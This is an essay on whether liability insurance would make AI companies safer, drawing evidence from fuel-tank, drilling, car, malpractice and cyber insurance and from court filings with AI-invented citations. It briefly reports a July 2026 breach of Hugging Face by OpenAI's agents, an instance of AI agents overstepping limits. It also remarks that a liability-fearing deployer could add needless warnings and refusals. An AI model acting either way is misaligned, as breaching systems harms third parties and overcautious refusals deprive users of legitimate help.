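Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang replied to this objection in 2025 by arguing that insurance moves the potential losses to a party able to assess the risk. Kvist has a commercial interest in this argument because he co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout also works. But it does answer part of the builder problem, because an insurer, unlike an ordinary inspector, pays if the house falls down and can refuse to cover a builder who won't let it examine the foundations.

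For this to work, the insurer must have enough to lose, and the earlier deployer's insurer did not when its limit was $1 million. The gap between the possible harm and the insurer's possible loss is far wider for a developer with a 4 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. If independent testing that costs $5 million a year would halve that chance, it would prevent an average of $200 million of harm a year but save an insurer with a $50 million limit an average of only $1 million a year.

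Reinsurance reduces the insurer's stake further. If reinsurers take 90 percent of the $50 million, the testing saves the insurer $100,000 a year. The reinsurers could demand the testing themselves, but they have less direct contact with the developer and may rely on what the insurer tells them.

Competition can also defeat the argument, because a rival insurer that underprices rare accidents may not notice for years. If it charges $500,000 a year for this policy, which should cost at least $2 million, it still has about a four-in-five chance of going five years without a claim. An underwriter there who earns a yearly bonus for sales is then in the same position as the executive with the untested product. Insurers that want to win market share while AI is new have good reason to underprice.

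The reply is therefore most convincing for losses that fall within the policy limit, happen often enough to expose a bad estimate, and are borne mostly by the insurer that did the checking. Chatbot errors fit this description better than a disaster caused by a frontier model does.

### A policy as proof of safety

According to Hindustan Times, insurers are selling specialist policies to the major AI companies as a way to reassure regulators and investors. Even a small policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and agreed to take some of it. Insurers often use simulated tests to estimate a system's error rate, so buying a policy can involve something like an audit.

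How reassuring this is depends on the terms. An insurer that accepts $2 million a year for a $50 million limit probably thinks the annual chance of a full payout is below 4 percent, because at 4 percent it would only break even before expenses. That is not very comforting if the event would do $10 billion of harm. If the policy excludes the worst events, the sale gives no evidence about how likely they are. A company that announces its cover without publishing the price, the exclusions and the test results is asking people to trust a judgment they can't examine.

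I would not dismiss the signal entirely.

A developer that lets an insurer test its system has at least shown it to someone with money at stake, and if the insurer refused to cover the system, that would be informative too.

### Can executives lose anything?

Taking insurance away from a company wouldn't necessarily expose its managers to losses. When a large company pays damages, its shareholders bear most of the cost. Taleb and Sandis estimate that between 2000 and 2010, American stock-market investors lost up to $2 trillion compared with holding cash or Treasury bills, while managers received more than $400 billion in pay.

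A company can have a lot of skin in the game while its managers have very little, because directors' and officers' insurance can cover the managers without covering the company. Side A of this insurance pays for claims against managers when the company legally can't or has no money to do so. Side B repays the company when it does cover them, and Side C covers the company when investors sue it over its securities. According to National Law Review's *Nvidia's Insurance Blind Spot* (2026), Nvidia, which faces two shareholder lawsuits filed in November 2026, reportedly has up to $900 million of Side A cover and no Side B or Side C. It would therefore pay its own legal costs and any settlement, and probably its executives' defence costs as well.

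In theory, these insurers should watch the managers they cover. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the industry for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007) and found that insurers neither monitored companies' governance during the policy nor managed the cost of defending lawsuits. The industry may have changed since then, but these findings give little reason to expect insurers to supervise AI executives closely.

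In October 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, suggested a different role for this insurance. He said that an insurer could in some circumstances deny directors' and officers' cover by using a safety issue reported internally under a White House accord on AI safety, according to Hindustan Times. Executives from six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the accord on 29 September. thezvi's *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety* reproduces the text, which calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives their reports. The accord creates no penalties and no supervising agency, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes.

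This could make it expensive for executives to ignore a warning. But a solvent company can still pay its executives' costs where the law allows, so losing the insurance would hurt them mainly if the company went bankrupt or wasn't allowed to pay. The threat of losing cover also gives executives a reason to keep problems out of written reports or away from the committee. According to thezvi, OpenAI already had such a committee before its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and the committee either didn't hear about the relevant problems or failed to act. A clause that withdrew cover only when executives ignored a report, and never because a report existed, would discourage reporting less.

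### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers who use AI to write court filings offer a test of whether personal exposure makes people careful. The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its accuracy, can look up a cited case fairly easily, and risks a fine or suspension. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the lawyers at first stood by the fake cases. If exposure quickly made people careful, such filings should have become rare after the fine.

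They have become much more common. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. Most of the American matters involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company, counted the American entries in Charlotin's database that involve lawyers and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total will be slightly more than double the 2025 total, which was about fifteen times the 2024 total.

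These counts can't show whether lawyers have become less careful. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 2 percent contain an invented case, then file 100,000 the next year and 0.5 percent do. The number of bad briefs rises from 200 to 500, even though the error rate falls by three-quarters. Courts may also have become better at spotting fakes. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares the known cases with roughly 200 million filings, which makes the problem look tiny, but that total includes filings written without AI. Nobody has a good estimate of how many AI-assisted filings there are or how many fakes go unnoticed.

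The tools haven't steadily improved either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 percent of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23 percent from the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024 and 6.57 percent from the later GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one false citation 22 percent of the time at the GPT-4o rate and 74 percent of the time at the GPT-5.1 rate. A lawyer who checked as often as in 2024 could therefore file more invented cases now. Newer models also cite more cases per document, so checking them takes more work.

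Individual cases are better evidence about care. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist, then submitted false citations twice more while the court was dealing with the problem. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The judge entered a default judgment against his client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59. According to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, a court fined an Illinois lawyer $10,000 and her firm $50,000 after another court had already sanctioned her for the same thing. Penalties evidently don't make everyone careful, though lawyers who became careful after a penalty don't appear in the records again.

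The usual penalty may be too small. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the American lawyer entries that list an amount. If checking a brief takes $900 of a lawyer's time, a $3,000 penalty justifies the work only if an unchecked brief has at least a 30 percent chance of being caught. Damage to the lawyer's reputation also deters, and some courts impose harsher penalties. In June 2026, for example, the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. But only 116 of the 587 American lawyer entries record a professional sanction, so few of these lawyers have been barred from practice even temporarily.

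People who represent themselves account for 885 of the American entries. They have no licence to lose, but they can lose their own case over a bad filing. Liu and colleagues point out that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. Having so much at stake gives them a reason to check their filings, but it doesn't give them the means.

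## Has insurance reduced accidents in other industries?

Economists have studied older kinds of insurance for decades and found that it sometimes reduces accidents and sometimes increases them. Accidents should rise as more people buy insurance if it mostly shields whoever chose a risk from the losses, and fall if insurers price risk accurately and check on their customers.

Comparing insured companies with uninsured ones gives only weak evidence of whether insurance reduces accidents. A company that expects accidents has more reason to buy cover, so insured companies may have more accidents even if insurance changes nobody's behaviour. A generally careful company may also be more likely to insure, which would make insurance look more effective than it is. Most of the better studies avoid this problem by tracking what happened after a law changed who had to be insured, or on what terms.

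### Fuel tanks in Michigan

In the 1980s, nearly all underground fuel tanks were bare steel, which can rust and let fuel leak into drinking water. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency required gas stations and other tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak. They could buy at least $1 million of private insurance or join a state fund that offered similar cover. Many stations were small businesses, and a serious leak could easily cost more than all of a station's future profits, so under liability alone they would have been judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owed.

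Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds. An owner typically paid $100 a year per tank, whether it was new fibreglass or thirty-year-old steel, and fuel taxes supplied most of the rest. The funds nominally required owners to meet federal technical standards, but officials rarely withheld payment. One official explained that "assured financing for cleanups is a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice". This arrangement is close to full cover at a flat premium, under which the deployer in the earlier $10 million example skipped its safety work.

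By the mid-1990s, claims had made the funds in Michigan and Illinois insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and left tank owners to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003. Where state funds existed, they were so cheap that practically every owner used them, so the comparison isn't skewed by riskier owners choosing one kind of cover over the other.

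The private insurers charged by risk. In 2004 one large insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Yin and colleagues estimate that a station with three 25-year-old tanks would save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year earlier, while spending the money sooner would cost it about $2,700. Under a state fund the station's fee would not fall, so it would do better to wait.

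| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues estimate that the difference came to more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

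About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from sites that stayed open throughout, and the other half came from sites that closed. The share of sites that closed was no larger in Michigan than in Illinois, but the ones that closed in Michigan were more prone to leaks. Taleb and Sandis wanted exposure to losses to remove bad risk-takers, and here premiums removed them, often before a leak.

The estimate of 3,000 leaks depends on the assumption that, without the change in insurance, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by as many points as Illinois's. But Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so its rate had more room to fall. If it had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 sites anyway, and the insurance would explain a difference of about 0.94 instead of 1.53. That is roughly 2,000 fewer leaks over eight years, which is still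 a large effect but a third smaller. The data don't show which assumption is right.

Private insurance also gave owners a reason to hide leaks, because a reported leak raised the premium. The increase was only 10 to 20 percent, or $150 to $300 a year for a station paying $1,500, while the federal penalty for concealment was $11,000 a day. State inspectors also checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. Large-scale hiding therefore seems unlikely, though Yin and colleagues couldn't rule it out. They also had no records of what owners spent on prevention, so they inferred it from evidence such as the number of tanks more than 20 years old, which stayed flat at Michigan's long-running sites and rose by 31 percent at those in Illinois.

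One law in one state is weak evidence for a general rule, and Yin and colleagues asked others to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds. A companion paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), reached a similar conclusion. It found that environmental insurance could lead firms to take efficient precautions where fines and safety mandates failed, because small firms escaped fines through bankruptcy and ignored the mandates.

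### Injured workers and contested claims

Tank insurers based premiums mostly on what they could observe about the tanks in the ground. Workers' compensation, which pays employees for injuries at work regardless of fault, relies more on past claims (experience rating), at least for larger employers.

*Systematic Review of the Prevention Incentives of Insurance and Regulatory Mechanisms for Occupational Health and Safety* (2007), by Emile Tompa, Scott Trevithick and Chris McLeod, found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries. It found stronger evidence that injuries fall when government inspectors cite and fine employers.

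This research often has to rely on claim counts, which can fall without anyone becoming safer, as with the legal work in the earlier $10 million example. If an employer prevents four injuries and gets four other claims rejected, the count falls by eight, but only four fewer people have been hurt.

Experience rating seems to lead employers both to improve safety and to manage claims more aggressively, as Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon found when they surveyed Quebec firms for *Determinants of Firm Workplace Health and Safety and Claims Management Practices* (2002). Some claims management is useful, such as finding lighter work for someone with a bad back, but some of it amounts to disputing valid claims or discouraging people from filing them. A survey of employers is a poor way to measure how much of each they do.

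A deployer whose premium rises with every successful complaint about its chatbot could fix the chatbot or make the complaint form hard to find. Tank insurers avoided most of this problem by basing premiums partly on the tank's age, which an owner can't dispute.

### Oil and gas drillers in Texas

Michigan changed the terms of cover that tank owners already had, while Texas made thousands of drillers obtain cover that most had previously avoided.

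A driller that goes bankrupt may leave behind unplugged "orphan wells", which can contaminate groundwater and which the state then has to plug. Four-fifths of drillers in Texas earned less than about $1 million a year from oil and gas. Around 2001, the state collected only about a third of the penalties it imposed for breaking drilling rules, usually because the company had closed and had no assets (Boomhower 2015, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*).

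A law passed in 2001 required every driller to post a bond when it renewed its annual licence. Nearly all drillers bought the bond from an insurer, which promised to pay the state, up to a fixed amount, if the driller left environmental costs behind. The insurer could then demand the money back from the driller. Unlike under liability insurance, a driller that can pay therefore still bears the loss, and the insurer loses money only when the driller can't pay.

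Insurers therefore cared a great deal about which drillers were likely to fail. A $25,000 bond covered up to ten wells. At the typical premium of 1 to 2.5 percent, it cost $250 to $625 a year, but a driller with weak finances or a bad safety record could pay 15 percent, or $3,750, and might also have to put up collateral.

Each driller had to meet the bond requirement in its own renewal month, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned these months by the date of each firm's first filing, so in any given month some drillers had bonds and otherwise similar ones didn't yet. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Boomhower used this difference in timing to measure the requirement's effect on the industry. Figures in Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* show that about 15 percent of drillers left the industry during the year of the change,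 compared with 9 percent the year before. The share that left was 28 percent among the smallest fifth of drillers and 7 percent among the largest fifth, where it was the same as the year before. Small drillers that obtained bonds also cut production by about 5 percent.

The environmental record improved at the same time:

- Departing drillers had been leaving behind about 16 orphan wells a month, and afterwards they left about 3.
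- Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter overall and by about a third among the smallest 80 percent of drillers.
- Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by about two-thirds relative to the number of active rigs.

Violations fell partly because drillers improved their practices and partly because the small drillers with the worst records left, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Large drillers' violations hardly changed, which fits the theory, since large firms could already pay for their own damage.

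Boomhower's evidence on which producers left is stronger than his evidence on pollution. His main pollution estimates compare Texas before and after the law, so other changes in those years could explain the results. He found no other new Texas rule likely to do so, and he used Louisiana, which had no such law, as a check. With that comparison, the orphan-well result hardly changed, but the estimated fall in blowouts shrank from 66 to 51 percent and became very imprecise, with the usual margin of error running from about 5 to nearly 100 percent.

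Another difficulty with the blowout result is that insurers had little at stake. A blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, but the largest standard bond was $250,000, so insurers had no strong reason to police blowouts. Boomhower also dates the fall in blowouts and violations from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any driller needed the new bond. Drillers may have cleaned up early to get a better rate, or the worst drillers may already have been winding down. Something unrelated to bonds may also have contributed.

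### Selling the well

A driller can avoid the cost of plugging an old well by selling it to someone who won't pay either. During the year of the change, about 16 percent of leases held by the smaller drillers changed hands, compared with 9 percent in the surrounding years. These transfers seem to have helped overall, because most of the production moved to larger firms with better records.

Transfers of oil and gas wells usually have worse results. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied wells in four states, including Texas, and found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. Five years after a sale, wells that no longer produced were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells that had stayed with the same owner, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life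 Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). The gap was widest for wells that small firms bought.

A larger bond would make such sales less attractive, since a weak buyer would have to pay an insurer to take the risk. But bonds are often small. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that the required amount was less than the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of 13 states. Under the Texas formula, a driller could cover 99 wells with a $50,000 bond, or about $500 a well. Plugging one now typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. So the Texas law improved behaviour even though insurers covered only a small fraction of the possible cost, probably because it raised prices for the weakest firms and let insurers turn them away.

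### Compulsory car insurance

Car insurance, by contrast, seems to have increased traffic deaths. Many American states made it compulsory between 1970 and 1998. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared traffic deaths across the states over those years and found that wider insurance led to more deaths. They also found that no-fault laws, which make each driver's own insurer pay for injuries and limit the right to sue the other driver, raised deaths by about 6 percent.

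Cohen and Dehejia used the insurance laws to isolate changes in coverage that drivers hadn't chosen. The method works only if the laws affected deaths in no other way. A state that tightened its insurance rules may also have changed its speed limits or its policing of drunk driving, and controls never fully account for such changes. State totals also can't show whether the newly insured drivers caused the extra deaths. Even so, these results are the best-known evidence that compulsory cover can increase deaths. They match the earlier example of the $6 million deployer, which did its safety work until the law made it buy full cover at a flat premium.

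One likely reason the same kind of law helped in Texas and did harm on the roads is repayment. A solvent driller owed the insurer whatever it paid out, while a driver's insurer absorbs the loss, apart from any later surcharge. Licensing probably mattered too. Texas could refuse to renew a driller's licence, so a firm that no insurer wanted had to leave the industry, whereas a bad driver can usually find cover at some price or drive without it.

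Insurers of that period also knew little about how their customers drove. They could see age, address and past accidents, but not whether someone braked late or drove at three in the morning.

### Drivers who accept tracking

*Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, studied a large American car insurer. New customers could let the insurer track their driving for a limited time in return for a possible discount on later premiums.

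Safer drivers were more likely to let the insurer track their driving, so simply comparing tracked and untracked customers would have exaggerated the effect of tracking. Jin and Vasserman corrected for this by comparing how tracked drivers' claims changed after tracking ended with how claims changed among customers who were never tracked. They estimated that drivers were about 30 percent safer while they were being tracked.

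This is a large effect for a modest intervention, but it was measured among volunteers at a single company, and the people who most need monitoring are the least likely to volunteer. Few customers accepted the offer, even though the average participant stood to gain, and the insurer had to offer large discounts to persuade those who did.

The estimate also relies on people driving worse after the tracking stops. For AI, this is a reason to prefer continuous monitoring over a single audit before the policy begins. A deployer that passes an audit in January has less reason to keep reviewing flagged outputs in June, particularly if the discount lasts all year. Continuous monitoring gives the insurer new grounds to raise the price or insist on a repair. But a company's logs contain trade secrets and customers' data, so the company will ask for a bigger discount to share them than a driver would.

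### Doctors who face smaller lawsuits

Between 2003 and 2005, several American states capped the damages that patients could win for pain and suffering, which reduced the malpractice losses that insurance would otherwise cover. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), by Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, compared hospitals in five of these states with hospitals in states that made no such change, and found that preventable injuries in hospital gradually became more common where the caps applied.

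The study's measure of harm comes from hospitals' patient records, so it partly depends on how staff code a complication. The states that capped damages also did so when malpractice premiums were rising sharply, and they may have differed from other states in ways that affected care. Still, the result matters because doctors typically have almost complete malpractice cover, as Danzon observed. If insurance removed all their reasons to fear a lawsuit, a cap on damages shouldn't have changed anything. Doctors still lose time and reputation when a patient sues, and hospitals often pay much of their own losses, so insurance evidently leaves them some skin in the game.

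A second study, *Defensive Medicine* (2019) by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, found no such harm. In the American military health system, active-duty patients treated at military hospitals can't sue for negligence, but their family members treated there can, and so can patients sent to civilian hospitals. Hospitals spent about 5 percent less on patients who couldn't sue, and those patients did no worse on any outcome the study could measure.

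The two studies may both be right. Military doctors work for a salary in an organisation with its own discipline, and a study of overall outcomes could miss a modest change in rare injuries. Together, the studies suggest that liability improves safety somewhat but also leads to some unnecessary tests. An AI deployer afraid of lawsuits could likewise add warnings and refusals that make its product worse without making it much safer.

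### Terms that go with fewer accidents

Premiums seem to work best when they depend on something the customer can change and the insurer can check cheaply. The tank tables did this, and the difference in premiums was big enough to pay for a better tank. The surcharge for a past leak was too small to matter much, since at $300 a year an owner would take more than thirty years to repay a $10,000 loss. In Michigan, the higher premium for an old tank probably did far more than the surcharge, although people in insurance often present experience rating, such as this surcharge, as the main answer to moral hazard.

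Refusing cover also helps reduce accidents, provided that a company can't operate without it. In Texas, this removed many of the drillers most likely to leave pollution behind. However, some of the firms that left were probably safe but poor, a loss that the pollution figures don't measure. An insurer with little information will treat such firms the same as unsafe ones.

Accidents rise, or at least fall more slowly, when everyone pays the same premium and bears little of the loss. State tank funds had both features and also rarely refused a claim. Compulsory car insurance premiums varied, but they reflected little of what drivers did. No-fault laws weakened liability itself, and insurers can't make up for that because they have no reason to prevent harm that nobody has to pay for.

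None of these studies isolates the effect of co-insurance. Michigan's private policies had deductibles of $5,000 or $10,000, but they introduced risk-based prices at the same time, so the leak figures can't show the effect of the deductible alone. The case for making an AI company bear a fixed percentage of each loss therefore still relies mostly on theory.

### Inspectors and laboratories

Supporters of AI insurance often point to safety work that insurers funded. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants to require AI developers to carry liability insurance, gives three examples in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026).

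The oldest example is the steam boiler. Boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century, and from 1866 a company in Hartford, Connecticut, sold boiler insurance together with regular inspections. Weil credits insurers with building the inspection system behind boiler safety. Insurers had a clear motive to prevent explosions, but governments and engineers were working on the problem too. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people, and American engineers published a national code soon afterwards. Steel also improved. We can't tell from the long decline in explosions how much credit insurers deserve.

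Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Fire insurers backed it because they needed to know which electrical products would burn buildings down. It later relied on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tests, and its mark now appears on billions of products. Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers who paid for its mistakes. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how many fires UL prevented, and it would be hard to do so now.

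Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund of the institute reported in 2011 that drivers of cars with a good rating in its side-impact test were 70 percent less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars with a poor rating. So the test measures something that matters in real crashes. This doesn't show that manufacturers improved their cars because of the ratings, though many clearly design for them.

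The institute also solved the problem that no single insurer wants to pay for research that benefits them all, because the industry shares the cost. AI insurers would have to do the same. Weil says that insurers who carry the risk do this work well only when the law requires insurance, the insured bear part of the cost, and the insurer has enough capital to cover the losses it takes on.

### What carries over to AI

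An insurer covering 1,000 Michigan sites in the early 1990s would have seen about 65 tank leaks a year, so it would have noticed quickly if a better tank halved that number. An insurer covering 1,000 AI deployers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major loss in a year, would expect one such loss a year. If a new safeguard halved the risk, the chance of a year with no major loss would rise from 37 to 61 percent. The insurer could wait many years before it had enough claims to tell whether the safeguard worked.

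Small chatbot errors are much more like leaks. A deployer with a million conversations a month can estimate its error rate from a sample, and an insurer can compare that rate with those of other deployers. The Michigan result gives some reason to hope that risk-based premiums would reduce these errors. It gives very little reason to hope that they would make rare disasters less likely, because the insurer would have to rely on tests and judgment to assess that risk.

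Tanks also changed slowly. Steel rusted in 1995 much as it had in 1985, so old claims were a good guide to new ones. A deployer may replace its AI model several times during one policy year, and the replacement can be worse, as a later ChatGPT model was in the citation tests by Liu and colleagues. Weil answers that insurers already write commercial policies for a year at a time, and that a major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a new assessment. These measures keep the contract up to date, but they don't show how often the new model will fail.

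Insurers would also need measures of AI risk comparable to a tank's age and walls. Weil suggests the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer releases the model. An insurer can verify computing power and the scale of release fairly easily, but charging for them, like charging by the number of users, doesn't reward anyone for making a system safer. Safety tests come closer to what insurers need, but nobody has yet shown which tests predict claims the way rust does.

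The Texas result may apply least to the largest AI developers. Compulsory bonds cut pollution there partly by moving production from small firms to bigger ones with cleaner records. The same rule might help somewhat with AI deployers, many of which are small and could disappear after a large judgment. But the gravest AI risks come from a handful of rich developers. Weil's example of weak safeguards and failed containment is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the price of a bond would not drive OpenAI out of business.

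If compulsory insurance applied to whoever operates a system, an AI developer could license a risky one to a thinly funded company, much as a large oil company can sell an old well. To prevent this, a rule would have to keep the original developer liable after the transfer, or set the required cover by the harm the system could do, whatever the size of the company running it.

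## Did cyber insurance make companies more secure?

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking, data theft and system failures. It is a closer precedent for AI than fuel tank insurance because computer networks change every month and outsiders can't see most of their weaknesses, whereas fuel tanks age slowly and can be inspected. Officials once hoped cyber insurance would spread good security practice, much as some people now hope AI insurance will spread good safety practice.

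### From stolen data to ransomware

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when someone stole their personal data. People who would never have known about a theft could now sue over it. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), these lawsuits were often the largest direct cost of a breach. The paper cites a 2015 Ponemon Institute study that put the average legal bill at $1.07 million per breached company, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating the breach and $170,000 for notifying people. The cyber insurance industry grew out of the policies insurers began selling to cover these bills.

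In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security met with experts in Washington to work out how to speed up the growth of the cyber insurance market. Officials thought insurers could do part of the government's job. An insurer sees many claims, so it could learn which defences stop attacks and give discounts to companies that used them. It could also update its requirements at each annual renewal, while a regulation can take years to pass.

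The US Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Insurance* (2021) reports that the share of one large broker's clients with cyber insurance rose from 26 percent in 2016 to 47 percent in 2020. But Schwarcz and Wolff say that most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount.

The prices that brokers gave GAO partly support this. Small organisations with strong security in low-risk industries paid about $1,400 to $3,000 per $1 million of cover, while policies for mid-sized companies averaged from about $5,000 to more than $10,000 for the same amount. Brokers also said that security affected the price. But GAO gave no price for a small, low-risk company with poor security, so its figures don't show by how much.

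Insurers then faced an unexpected rise in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. Covington's *The Ransomware Pandemic* (2022) cites an estimate that recorded attacks rose from 188 million in 2019 to 304 million in 2020. According to Gallagher's *Global Cyber Market Update* (2021), the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims, rose at 14 of the 20 largest cyber insurers in 2020.

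Covington, a law firm, reports that the broker Marsh saw premiums rise 100 percent in the United States and 73 percent in the United Kingdom. American companies paid about $6.5 billion for cyber cover in 2021, according to NAIC (2022), the association of state insurance regulators. GAO's figure for 2019 was $3.1 billion.

Trout blames the bad years on the pandemic. He points out that staff suddenly worked from home on insecure systems, and that loss ratios later returned to their earlier levels. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019, before the pandemic. GAO's figures partly fit both accounts. The loss ratio on separate cyber policies doubled from 16 percent in 2016 to 33 percent in 2019, but that was still below the 40 to 60 percent that insurers typically aim for.

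Even if Trout is right, that gives AI insurers little reassurance, because something outside their models could just as easily change how people use AI. Their past claims would then be no better a guide to future losses than cyber insurers' past claims were in 2020.

### Why insurers learned so little

Insurers were supposed to learn from claims, but they had few. Companies had to report stolen personal data but could usually keep other attacks secret, and many did to protect their reputations. The information insurers did have also went out of date, because attackers changed their methods once companies defended against the old ones.

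Insurers also had trouble judging a company's security before selling it a policy. Most relied on long questionnaires. Suppose an insurer asks whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, as well as a password. The company truthfully answers yes because it has turned this on for staff email. But it has forgotten an old account that a former contractor used to log in remotely, and an attacker gets in with that account's stolen password. The insurer can't tell from the answer that some accounts are unprotected.

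A technical inspection might find the old account. But if a policy brings in $20,000 a year and the inspection costs $15,000, the insurer has little left to pay claims. It can spread the cost over several years only if the customer stays, and a customer who dislikes the inspection can leave for a rival that asks less. Schwarcz and Wolff write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that brokers and clients press insurers to keep their checks light, and that many insurers still use questionnaires to avoid upsetting customers.

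Insurers could also have learned by investigating attacks. However, the lawyers they supply to oversee these investigations sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because victims could use the record against the customer in court. An insurer with 500 ransomware claims may therefore not know how many of those companies had multi-factor authentication, and so can't estimate how much it helps or how much to adjust premiums for it.

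The last problem is that many companies use the same software. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss every year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never have more than 20 claims. If a single fault in a cloud service they all use would cause every loss, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers have responded by restricting how much cyber cover they sell and excluding some catastrophes, such as attacks by foreign governments.

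Insurers also pass much of the risk to reinsurers, which makes expensive inspections even harder to justify. The broker Gallagher cites a figure of 62 percent for the share of cyber insurance that goes to reinsurers.

Most of these problems apply to AI. Companies don't have to report most AI failures, and thousands of deployers depend on the same few models. The prompts, permissions and human checks around a model are at least as hard to describe in a questionnaire as a computer network. But many AI failures are accidents, with no attacker looking for a way around each new defence, which favours AI insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff accept this, but think rapid changes in AI will make old data nearly as unreliable as in cyber insurance.

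### Harder terms after 2020

After the ransomware losses, insurers started to do some of what officials had hoped for in 2012. Gallagher reported in mid-2021 that virtually every insurer wanted customers to attest to having at least some safeguards, likely including multi-factor authentication, backups and staff training. Many refused to quote companies that lacked some of them. Insurers that did quote these companies were likely to demand premium increases of 100 to 200 percent, while companies with all the required safeguards saw increases of 40 to 60 percent.

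Suppose two companies had each been paying $100,000 a year. The one with the safeguards would now pay between $140,000 and $160,000, and the one without them between $200,000 and $300,000, if it could get insurance at all. The safeguards would save the first company at least $40,000 a year, which might be enough to pay for them.

Insurers also made customers bear more of each loss. Brown & Brown's *Cyber Market Update Q3 2021* (2021) says that some insurers raised deductibles by up to 500 percent or set a minimum deductible of $1 million. Some also required co-insurance for ransomware and set a sublimit, which is a lower limit for one kind of loss. Insurance Insider US's *AIG introduces ransomware co-insurance and sub-limits at 1.1 cyber renewals* reported that AIG, one of the largest cyber insurers, introduced both, starting with policies renewed on 1 January. Corvus' *Change Healthcare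 Hack* says that AIG's change applied to all accounts and left customers with half the cost of digital extortion losses.

Co-insurance of 50 percent is high, and it was enough to make the safety work worthwhile in the earlier $10 million example. If a company has a 5 percent chance each year of a $2 million ransomware loss, and multi-factor authentication would halve that chance, the safeguard prevents $50,000 of losses a year on average. With 50 percent co-insurance, the company saves $25,000 of that. If the safeguard also cuts its premium by $40,000, it saves $65,000 in total.

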